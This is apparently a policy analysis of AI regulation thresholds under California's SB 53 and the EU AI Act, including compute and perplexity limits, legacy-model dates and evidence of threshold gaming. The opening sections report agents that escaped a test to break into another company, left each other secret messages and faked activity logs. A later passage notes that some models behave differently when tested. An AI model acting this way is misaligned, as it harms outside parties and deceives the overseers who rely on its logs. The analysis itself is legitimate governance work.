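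SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

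KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the law's wording seems to support them. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether its agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophe condition the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

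When they wrote in July, they also didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which strengthens the case for deception. Snow spoke before METR's report came out in late August, but the catastrophe condition would still be a good reason to reach the same conclusion.

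Lowering California's compute threshold to 10^25 operations would not have made the incident reportable, because it would have failed the harm tests whether the models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or ten times as many. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

For other companies, whether such an incident is reportable could depend on the 10^26 line. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that this comparison includes training after pretraining. SB 53 counts that training too. If one of the models below the line broke into another company, a broader definition of an incident would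 not make the break-in reportable, because the reporting duty covers only models above the line.

California may change both parts of the law. In November 2026, an expert review recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If lawmakers applied those standards to all AI companies, developers would gain less by staying under a compute threshold.

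OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. The dispute is partly about Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exclusion puts internal tests outside the Act.

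Recital 97 and the guidelines can both be cited for the opposing view. The recital says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the guidelines treat pretraining as the start of a model's lifecycle. It is also hard to describe a break-in at another company as just a test. The argument for coverage would be weakest if none of the models involved had been released. In that case, a developer might have no duty to report even if its model were far above 10^25 FLOP.

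### Raising or lowering the line

EU legislators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when only the largest models were near it. Some companies have since asked for a higher figure. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a run at 10^25 FLOP is now well under 1 percent of their size. Many people have also used and tested models as strong as those at the frontier in 2023, and regulators could spend their time better on newer ones.

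Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the thresholds. If they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a developer now needs only about 6 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in October 2023, when the US executive order set its threshold at that level. A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of capability would have to fall below 10^25.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is meant to cover. A law aimed at the few most advanced models needs a threshold that rises as developers train with more compute. If lawmakers are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold, but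 the EU's concern with systemic risk still applies when a dangerous ability becomes common.

Anthropic included its recommended US threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress. On 17 October, David Sacks asked in a post responding to the bill whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

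A rough calculation supports his view that costs are falling. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million. If prices fell in line with the 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the 10^25 run would cost about $4 million after three years.

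These costs cover only the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments. They are much lower than the hypothetical compute bill in the previous section, so the same compliance cost would be a heavier burden. A fixed line at 10^25 would gradually reach smaller developers, but it is still an exaggeration to say it would reach most of Silicon Valley, because most start-ups adapt existing models or pay to use them and never pretrain a large one.

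Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by combining the 10^25 threshold with a revenue limit like the one California uses for its heavier duties. Small developers above the threshold might then have to file only a short report. Sacks's own distinction between frontier companies and everyone else also suggests basing the duties on the company rather than the size of each model.

### Regulating the company

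Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made that proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate a developer once its spending on AI research and development passes a high level, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its models, including how well it guards them against theft and how it uses them internally. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*, which he advised on.

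To escape such a rule, a company above the limit would have to cut its total research budget, so shrinking a particular AI model would gain it nothing. Suppose, in the previous section's model, that research spending has the same diminishing returns as compute, the limit is $1 billion and compliance costs $20 million. A company would then cut its budget to the limit only if it otherwise wanted to spend between $1 billion and about $1.2 billion. If its budget tripled every year, it would pass through that range in two months.

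Company-based duties also suit cases like the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would be responsible for containing its agents whether or not it had released the models, and nobody would need to add up the models' training compute.

The main weakness is that a small company can have a dangerous model, particularly if it builds on one that a larger company has made freely available. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law covering only the most expensive and largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A spending limit as high as $1 billion has the same problem, and it could also miss a developer whose unusually good methods require little money.

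Companies could also use accounting to stay below a threshold based on research spending. They would have to decide which salaries and chips to count as AI research and which as customer service, and a company with several subsidiaries might divide the spending among them. California already counts affiliates' revenue together to prevent this kind of splitting. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a poor measure of AI work, and a well-funded laboratory may have hardly any revenue before its first product.

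These problems are a good reason to use both tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combining them. A spending threshold would cover large developers whatever the size of their next model, and a compute threshold with light duties would cover capable models from smaller developers. Mostly small developers would then be able to game the thresholds, and they would have less to gain from it because their duties would be light.

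### Testing what the model can do

A law could instead apply its strictest duties to any model that shows certain capabilities in tests, such as finding serious software flaws without help. This addresses the problems of distillation and better algorithms, because the result doesn't depend on how the model acquired the ability. It would also exempt a large but harmless model from those duties.

Capability tests come late, however, because a developer can measure most abilities only once the model has them. By then, someone may already have stolen the model, or agents running on it may have escaped the sandbox. The tests therefore can't replace early notice of a large training run.

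Thresholds based on capability test scores also give developers a new line to stay below. A score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's best performance and which tools they let it use, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with reporting. If a duty depends on what a risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has an incentive to do it less rigorously or skip it. Independent testers with deep access could reduce this problem, but they would cost much more than checking a compute estimate.

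Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki is also concerned about abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and proposes a more general measure partly for this reason.

### Limiting pretraining loss

That measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. For each token in a sample of text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

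loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2. The measure reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is not exempt.

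Pachocki's article, dated 22 November 2026, includes OpenAI's own perplexity figures, which companies normally keep secret. It proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

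The perplexity limit would be a voluntary ceiling. A developer that reaches a compute threshold can pay to comply and carry on, but one that reaches the perplexity limit would have to stop until the milestone was met. Developers would therefore gain far more from crossing the limit and be much more tempted to game the measure.

One difficulty is that loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. The loss per token is 0.90 if the developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, but 0.69 if it splits the passage into 1,700. An auditor could solve this by testing both models on the same text and dividing each model's total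 loss by the number of characters.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomes the disclosure and has published Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and limiting it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so leaves the pretraining loss unchanged.

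Three OpenAI models illustrate how much that later stage can add. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, OpenAI reported scores of about 54 percent for GPT-4o, 71 percent for GPT-4.5 and 83 percent for o3. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o. Outside researchers generally believe that OpenAI made o3 by adding extensive reinforcement learning to a model in the GPT-4o family. If so, o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite starting from a weaker pretrained model, and a limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 rather than o3.

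Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates this gap for models that anyone can download. Among those that use step-by-step reasoning, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that also held for the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly once a limit left later training as the companies' only way to improve. They would presumably put more money and researchers into it, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

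The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives qualified support to limiting pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure, and give a deliberately silly example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, the worst possible score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

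Auditors would catch that trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to reveal any ability the company has deliberately hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to stop training its models to predict the next token, or to change how it divides text. Either change would make its figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

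They also think later training alone may be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They warn that unused algorithmic advances would accumulate while the limit was in force, and that a company could use them if it broke the agreement. They would therefore like to restrict algorithmic progress as well.

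They still favour adopting the limit, because even a temporary delay would be useful and companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They think egregious gaming would probably come to light, but that depends on having someone to look for it. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge whether companies comply, and Pachocki doesn't specify who that would be.

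## The EU AI Act's dates and the incentive to release early

A developer whose model is far above every compute threshold can still delay its duties by releasing the model early enough. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models that were on the EU market before that date, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. Lawyers call this grandfathering, and the models it covers are called legacy models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

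### One day before and one day after

Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. One releases its model in the EU on 1 August 2025 and the other on 3 August.

| Period | Released 1 August 2025 | Released 3 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | No duties due yet | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content and all the systemic-risk duties; the Commission can't fine |
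| 2 August 2026 to 1 August 2027 | No duties due yet | The same duties; the Commission can demand information, test the model, request a recall and fine |
| From 2 August 2027 | All the duties, with allowances for missing records of past training; the Commission can fine | The same duties and the same powers, without those allowances |

The first company gets two more years to comply because it released its model two days earlier. It would have lost them if it had finished the model in June and tested it through July and August. In its guidelines, the European Commission expected notice by mid-August 2025 from any provider that had trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August.

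Some of the advantage lasts beyond 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that providers of legacy models don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. So a company with poor records of its training data had an extra reason to release before the date.

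Only a release in the EU counts, so a model launched in the United States in July 2025 and in Europe that September has no legacy status. But the Commission counts many kinds of use as placing a model on the EU market, including offering it through a chatbot, a public download or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), and using it internally for work that is essential to a product or service. A company might therefore argue that a model it had never sold separately was on the EU market in July because one of its products depended on the model.

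### Later versions from the same developer

Developers keep improving a model after its release, and a version released in 2026 may inherit legacy status from one released in July 2025. The Commission's lifecycle rule treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. This makes the compute count stricter but appears to make the dates more lenient, because section 5.3 of the guidelines applies the 2027 deadline to legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which would include the 2026 version.

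Later versions can be much stronger than the original. OpenAI's o3, for example, probably began as a model in the GPT-4o family, although OpenAI released both before August 2025. A developer that made a similar improvement to a legacy model in 2026 could claim that the new version had until August 2027 to comply.

The same reasoning could delay the stricter duties for a model that crosses the compute threshold after release. If a developer released a model just below 10^25 FLOP in July 2025 and further training took it above the threshold in 2026, it would become a systemic-risk model. But under the lifecycle rule it would still be the same model, so the systemic-risk duties would presumably also not apply until 2027.

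Most of the law firms that have commented interpret the lifecycle rule in a way that supports this. Freshfields describes the model as the same throughout its development and use unless another actor significantly modifies it. Orrick goes further, writing that later work by or for the original provider is "never a new model". Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* applies the rule directly to legacy status and is more cautious. It says the guidelines support the argument that a provider keeps legacy status when it modifies its own model, but it considers the answers partial and recommends weighing all the relevant documents. A new large pretraining run would end legacy status.

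Clifford Chance also notes that the Commission's earlier working documents would have treated a model as new if the original provider's changes used more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines apply that test only to changes made by other companies.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) is more cautious. It advises providers, and companies that build on their models, to consider whether a change is significant enough to create a new model. It reports cases where fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do, with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. But in those cases, institutions were adapting models that others had released openly. The Commission's guidelines are much clearer about a provider's own later work, so this warning probably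 matters less to the original developer.

The structure of Article 111 also favours the developer. Under its second paragraph, an older high-risk AI system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. The third paragraph, on general-purpose models, has no such condition. Legislators amended the article in 2026 but left the third paragraph unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. They could have added a similar condition then if they had wanted updates to end a model's legacy status.

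The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might decide that the transition was meant to give companies time to make existing products comply, and that a far more capable version released a year later is not an existing product.

The Commission also leaves unclear what counts as a new large pretraining run. It defines one as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities, but gives no minimum size. If a developer took a legacy model trained on 15 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 trillion in the same way, that might be further development of the old model or a second foundational run. Distillation is also hard to classify. The guidelines cite it as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to draw, and so define "model" broadly. But a smaller model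 that learns from a legacy model often starts with fresh parameters and has its own long training run, which makes it look new.

Outsiders would struggle to check a claim of legacy status, because companies seldom disclose which pretraining run a model came from. The Commission may not know either, since the provider of a legacy model doesn't have to give it any documentation until August 2027. The Commission can now demand information, but it would first need a reason to do so.

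The question could come up in an enforcement case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from tests, which it may open in December 2026 or January 2027. The legal dispute so far is about the Act's exemption for research. But if a model in such a case came from a pretraining run that was on the EU market before August 2025, its provider could also argue that its duties to assess risks and report incidents had not yet begun.

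### Changes made by another company

The rules are stricter for a company that modifies someone else's legacy model. If the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Clifford Chance concludes that the new rules then seem to apply to the company from August 2025.

This can give two companies very different obligations for the same work. If the developer of a legacy model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP uses another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it in 2026, the developer can argue that it doesn't have to comply until August 2027. An independent company that did the same training would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its modification immediately.

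Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published about two weeks before the guidelines, argued that every modified version of a legacy model should inherit its status, whoever made the changes. The law firm thought it would be farcical for a small adjustment to create duties when the whole original model had none. It also pointed out that a company can't properly document its changes to a model's architecture if the original has no regulatory documentation to build on.

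The Commission's approach resolves the first objection, because small adjustments fall well below a third of the original compute. It resolves only part of the second. A company that makes a large change has to document only that change, but it may still need information that the original developer doesn't have to provide yet. Extending legacy status to everyone would have solved this, but it would also have let companies build on older open models for two years without any of these duties, however much they added.

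A company can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the modified model with the original developer. The guidelines suggest that control over a model's weights (its parameters) may help determine who has modified it, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. A developer that keeps the weights can argue more strongly that the modification is its own and that the model retains its legacy status.

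### How far a developer would move a release

Beating the date is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs to hurry. Let d be the number of weeks by which a developer would have to advance its release, and let G be the value of beating the date. Suppose that advancing the release costs a·d², where a is the cost of the first week. The developer rushes if

a·d² < G, which means d < √(G/a)

The cost rises with the square of d because the developer has presumably planned to release at the time that suits it best. Moving the release by a few days takes little extra effort, perhaps some overtime. Each further week adds more to the cost than the last, because the developer has to give up work that matters more to the quality of the model.

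Suppose, using invented figures, that G is $10 million and a is $0.4 million. The square root of G/a is then 5, so the developer would rush any model it had planned to release up to five weeks after the date. Advancing a release by three weeks would cost $3.6 million and leave a net gain of $6.4 million. Advancing it by six weeks would cost $14.4 million, which is more than G, so the developer would keep its original plan and comply.

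If every developer had these costs, releases would cluster just before 2 August 2025, and there would be almost none for the next five weeks. If planned releases were spread evenly over the year, about a tenth of them would move earlier. G would have to quadruple to extend the five weeks to ten, so even a large G moves releases by a limited amount.

### What legacy status is worth

The year without fines makes legacy status less valuable. A company that released its model on 3 August 2025 had duties from the start, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The guidelines describe enforcement against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that the Commission cares more about whether a company complies by then than about every delay in the first year. For a developer willing to take the legal risk of not complying in the first year, legacy status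 mainly offered protection in the second. Halving G to $5 million in the example reduces the longest worthwhile rush from five weeks to about three and a half.

Developers could get some of the same relief as an early release by signing the EU's code of practice. The European Commission promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, and would work with them so that they could release models in the EU without delay. It can also count signatories' commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that intended to sign anyway had less to gain from releasing before the deadline, because it was already doing much of the compliance work.

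Enforcement has also been fairly gentle so far. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expects to intensify after August 2026, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may make companies expect less leniency, but a developer choosing a release date in mid-2025 couldn't have known about them.

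Many models don't stay on sale long enough to use the whole two years. If the $10 million saving builds up evenly over 24 months, a developer that retires its model after eight months saves only $3.3 million and would rush by less than three weeks. If it released the model in early August 2025 and withdrew it in April 2026, the model would be off the market before the Commission could impose fines. But under the lifecycle rule, G also includes the savings on any later versions from the same pretraining run. A developer that expected to keep building on one run for two years therefore had much more to gain from rushing than one that planned to start a new run within months.

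The incentive to release a model early also depended on when the developer's next one was due. A company with another large model due in autumn 2025 had to set up a compliance programme by then. Rushing the first model would save the cost of testing and documenting it, but would delay the cost of the programme by only a few months. Legacy status was therefore worth more to a company that released models rarely.

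Private lawsuits affect G in both directions. Simmons & Simmons warned that companies could face lawsuits over non-compliant models from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could act. Legacy status protects a provider from claims that it has already broken these duties, so the threat of a lawsuit makes that status more valuable. But it doesn't protect the provider from claims under other laws, such as copyright or product liability. A developer mainly worried about a copyright lawsuit over its training data would have gained little by releasing in July. Its commercial customers might also want the documentation the Act requires, and then it would have to produce much of it anyway.

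### What rushing costs

Developers usually run their final safety tests, and make the resulting fixes, shortly before a release. If a company has to cut five more weeks from its schedule, it will probably take some of them from this work. Any harm may become apparent only later, when users discover a dangerous ability that more testing would have revealed.

Suppose a five-week rush raises the chance of a $100 million failure by 4 percentage points. That adds $4 million to the rush's expected cost, bringing it to $14 million, which is more than the developer would gain. If this extra cost also grows with the square of the number of weeks, *a* rises from $0.4 million to $0.56 million, and the longest worthwhile rush falls from five weeks to a little over four.

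Damage to reputation is hard to estimate but could easily matter more. Customers may leave after one bad release, and a leading company has more of them to lose. If it is obviously rushing to release before the date, it may also lose goodwill at the AI Office, which will supervise all its later models. A small developer with few customers has less to lose, although a serious failure could put it out of business.

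The lifecycle rule could make a rush much cheaper, because a developer may be able to release an early version by the date and improve it afterwards. It might call the early version a preview, limit how much each customer can use it, and keep working on the same pretrained model. If that lowered a to $0.1 million, the longest worthwhile rush would double to ten weeks. The preview could be free, but it would have to be a genuine commercial offering in the EU, and a private trial with a few testers might not qualify.

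In 2025, developers had little time to take advantage of this. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the date, and its earlier working documents had suggested that a large update could create a new model. A company could have guessed that the Commission would drop that idea, but bringing a release forward by months on a guess would have been risky. Developers elsewhere will have much longer to plan if their legislators copy the rule.

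### Expecting a postponement

A developer has less reason to rush if it thinks lawmakers will move the date. If they do, a model released on its original schedule is still early enough, and the money spent on hurrying is wasted. Let q be the probability of a postponement that is long enough to cover the planned release. The expected value of rushing is then (1 − q)·G, and the developer rushes if

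d < √((1 − q)·G/a)

With the original figures and a q of 60 percent, the longest worthwhile rush falls from five weeks to a little over three. A company almost certain of a delay would hardly rush.

On 1 July 2025, Simmons & Simmons reported that member states and EU institutions were discussing postponing the rules for general-purpose models, and argued that a delay would give developers much-needed legal certainty. The code of practice and the guidelines, both of which developers would need to work out how to comply, still weren't out. Several companies and other groups called on the EU to "stop the clock". According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the Commission kept the original dates but promised a collaborative and gradual approach to enforcement.

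A company that had expected a delay and waited until the guidelines came out had two weeks left to change its plans. It could still release a nearly finished model early, but it might no longer have time for five weeks' work. Uncertainty about a date can therefore prevent some rushing even if the date never moves. But uncertainty also discourages companies from preparing to comply, so lawmakers shouldn't create it on purpose.

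Companies that make or use high-risk AI systems did get a postponement. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about how to treat products already covered by EU safety legislation. The Council adopted the final text on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute, because the original deadline was 2 August. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

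The compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices is August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the regulation as a broad pause.

The amended Article 111 moved the cut-off for exempting older high-risk systems back by 16 months, along with the date the rules apply. A company that hurried to release a hiring tool by 2 August 2026 to avoid the rules could have released it a year later and still qualified. Companies may now have a strong incentive to release before the new cut-off, because an older system stays exempt indefinitely as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have a 2030 deadline to comply.

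After one postponement, companies may reasonably expect another. They have less reason to expect one for general-purpose models, because the Commission kept the dates for these models in 2025 and legislators didn't change them in 2026. A developer with a legacy model could still hope for an extension beyond August 2027, but failing to prepare would be a considerable risk. It may prefer to withdraw an old model from the EU shortly before the deadline, particularly if few customers still use it and the records of its training data are poor.

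### Other ways to design a transition

A law could grant the transition period to models whose main pretraining run started before a certain date, regardless of release date. A company already training a model would then gain nothing by cutting its tests short. But more models would qualify, including some released a year or more after the rules began to apply. Regulators would also have to verify when each run started, which is harder than checking a release date.

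Developers might respond by starting runs early. A company could train a model for one day before the deadline, pause, and do nearly all the work months later. To prevent this, the law could require a developer to have used at least half the planned compute by the date, though the regulator would then have to check the plan as well. Lawmakers could also choose a date that had already passed when they announced the rule. No one could then start a run to qualify, but companies that had begun training just after that date would complain, with some justification, that the rules had changed after they started.

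Legacy status could instead end when the developer makes a major update, as it does for high-risk systems. Early previews would then be much less useful, because the finished version would have to comply. But a major update is hard to define. A developer can stay below a limit of a third of the original compute, and the experience of Technology's Legal Edge with fine-tuning suggests that much smaller changes can matter. A definition based on capabilities would catch more of those changes, but it would require testing and invite disputes over the results.

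Such a rule could also discourage developers from improving the safety of older models. A company might leave a known weakness in place if fixing it could trigger two years' worth of postponed duties at once. The law could exempt security fixes and changes that only reduce risk, but developers often combine these with other improvements in the same update.

Shorter notice would give companies less time to rearrange their plans, but it would have to be very short to stop a developer from moving a release forward by only five weeks. Even California's three months left time to release a nearly finished model early. Rushing would be harder with less notice because developers would have to do the same work in fewer weeks, but companies that intend to comply would have less time too. Simmons & Simmons already considered the few weeks between the EU's expected guidance and the August 2025 deadline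 too short for complex compliance work. Regulators could compensate by holding off on fines for a year, as the EU did, though they would have to rely on companies' goodwill in the meantime.

Lawmakers could also choose a shorter transition. The 2026 amendments set one of four months for the rule that providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as AI-generated. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If legacy general-purpose models had received four months instead of 24, and the value of the transition to the developer had shrunk in proportion, G in the example would have been about $1.7 million and the longest worthwhile rush about two weeks. The drawback is that companies with several older models and poor records would have had to document all of them by December 2025 or withdraw them from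 the EU.

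## Have developers trained just below the thresholds?

Release dates are public, but training compute usually isn't, so it is harder to tell whether a developer kept a model small because of a law than whether it released one early. The best evidence would be an internal document that weighs the burden of complying against the drawbacks of a smaller run. It would also help if a company publicly admitted staying under a threshold, or cut a planned run soon after lawmakers announced one. Without such evidence, outsiders can look for bunching of models just below a threshold, as Kleven and Waseem did with incomes in Pakistan.

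Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act. But they published their paper in June 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so their finding is weak evidence about what developers have done since.

If a company admitted to gaming the threshold, the admission would be convincing because it would invite the Commission to designate the model. A denial would be much weaker evidence, since a company that had gamed the threshold would probably deny it too.

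### The models near each line

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP, and gives compute estimates for 25 of them. The newest models are from about mid-2025, so the list roughly describes the field when the EU's duties began. To find them, Epoch reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips for a training run of this size, then checked leaderboards for strong models from other developers. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold but might be above it.

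| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra |
| 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large 2 |
| 2.6 to 3.9 × 10^25 | 6 | Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4o, Grok-2 |
| 4.0 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 | GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
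| No figure, but probably above 10^25 | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The first row has six models, almost as many as the second. It should have few if developers were avoiding the EU's threshold. At the $20 million compliance cost in the earlier example, they would shrink any run planned at up to 1.59 times the threshold, which would leave the row empty.

That is weak evidence against widespread gaming before August 2025. Developers chose the size of all six models before the duties applied. Three come from Saudi or Chinese companies (Aramco, Huawei and Zhipu) that may have cared little about European law. A fourth, Inflection-2.5, may belong below the line. Its developer said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch calculates as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch raised its estimate to 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much.

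Any cluster of models near a threshold is hard to interpret, because lawmakers and engineers both like round numbers and some models will be close to the line for reasons unrelated to the law. Inflection-2's developer, for example, reported a figure of 10^25 FLOP in November 2023, shortly before EU legislators agreed on the same number.

Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the number of models above 10^25 went from twelve to more than thirty between 20 April and 2 May 2026. New releases can't explain most of the increase, because every model on Epoch's list of 33 was already out or in training by mid-2025. The count of twelve was probably out of date or based on a narrower definition.

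Epoch AI updates its wider database every day, according to *Data on AI Models* (2025), but can't record figures that developers don't disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading laboratories are disclosing less than they used to.

Much less is public about models near 10^26 FLOP. Only two models in the table are above that line, and Epoch AI labels its figure for one of them, Claude Opus 4, as speculative. The largest run Epoch knew of in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Based on trends in spending and chips, Epoch has projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If there are fewer, developers might have been avoiding the line, or the trend might have slowed.

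### Why a bunching test has little power

Suppose 30 models are spread evenly on a log scale between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If that range is divided into 30 bands, each 0.1 wide in log10 units, each band has about one model. The expected gap, from the threshold to 1.59 times the threshold, is two bands wide and would normally contain about two models. If the developers of both models shrank them to fit under the threshold, the band just below it would have about three models instead of one.

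Chance often produces patterns like this. A range that should contain two models on average will be empty about 14 percent of the time, even if no developer is avoiding it.

A better test would look at all three bands together. Without gaming, about a third of their models should be in the band below the threshold, so the test would check whether the share is significantly higher than that. If every developer in the range responded to the law, and researchers knew every model's exact compute, this test would detect the response about 58 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only half responded, it would detect the response about 18 percent of the time.

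Researchers don't know the exact compute, though. Epoch AI can calculate a fairly precise figure when a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, but for many closed models it has to infer compute from test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is 0.34 on the log10 scale, which is wider than the three bands combined.

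One of Epoch's checks involved Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is just below the EU's line. It used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its test scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, so an outsider relying on the scores would have put it near the top of the expected gap. If the errors follow a bell curve with the average size that Epoch found, a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 46 percent chance of appearing to be above the line.

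Exact figures for 300 models would solve most of these problems, because the same response would then move about 20 models instead of two. But few companies can afford training runs of this size. Kleven and Waseem could see bunching clearly because they had a whole country's tax records.

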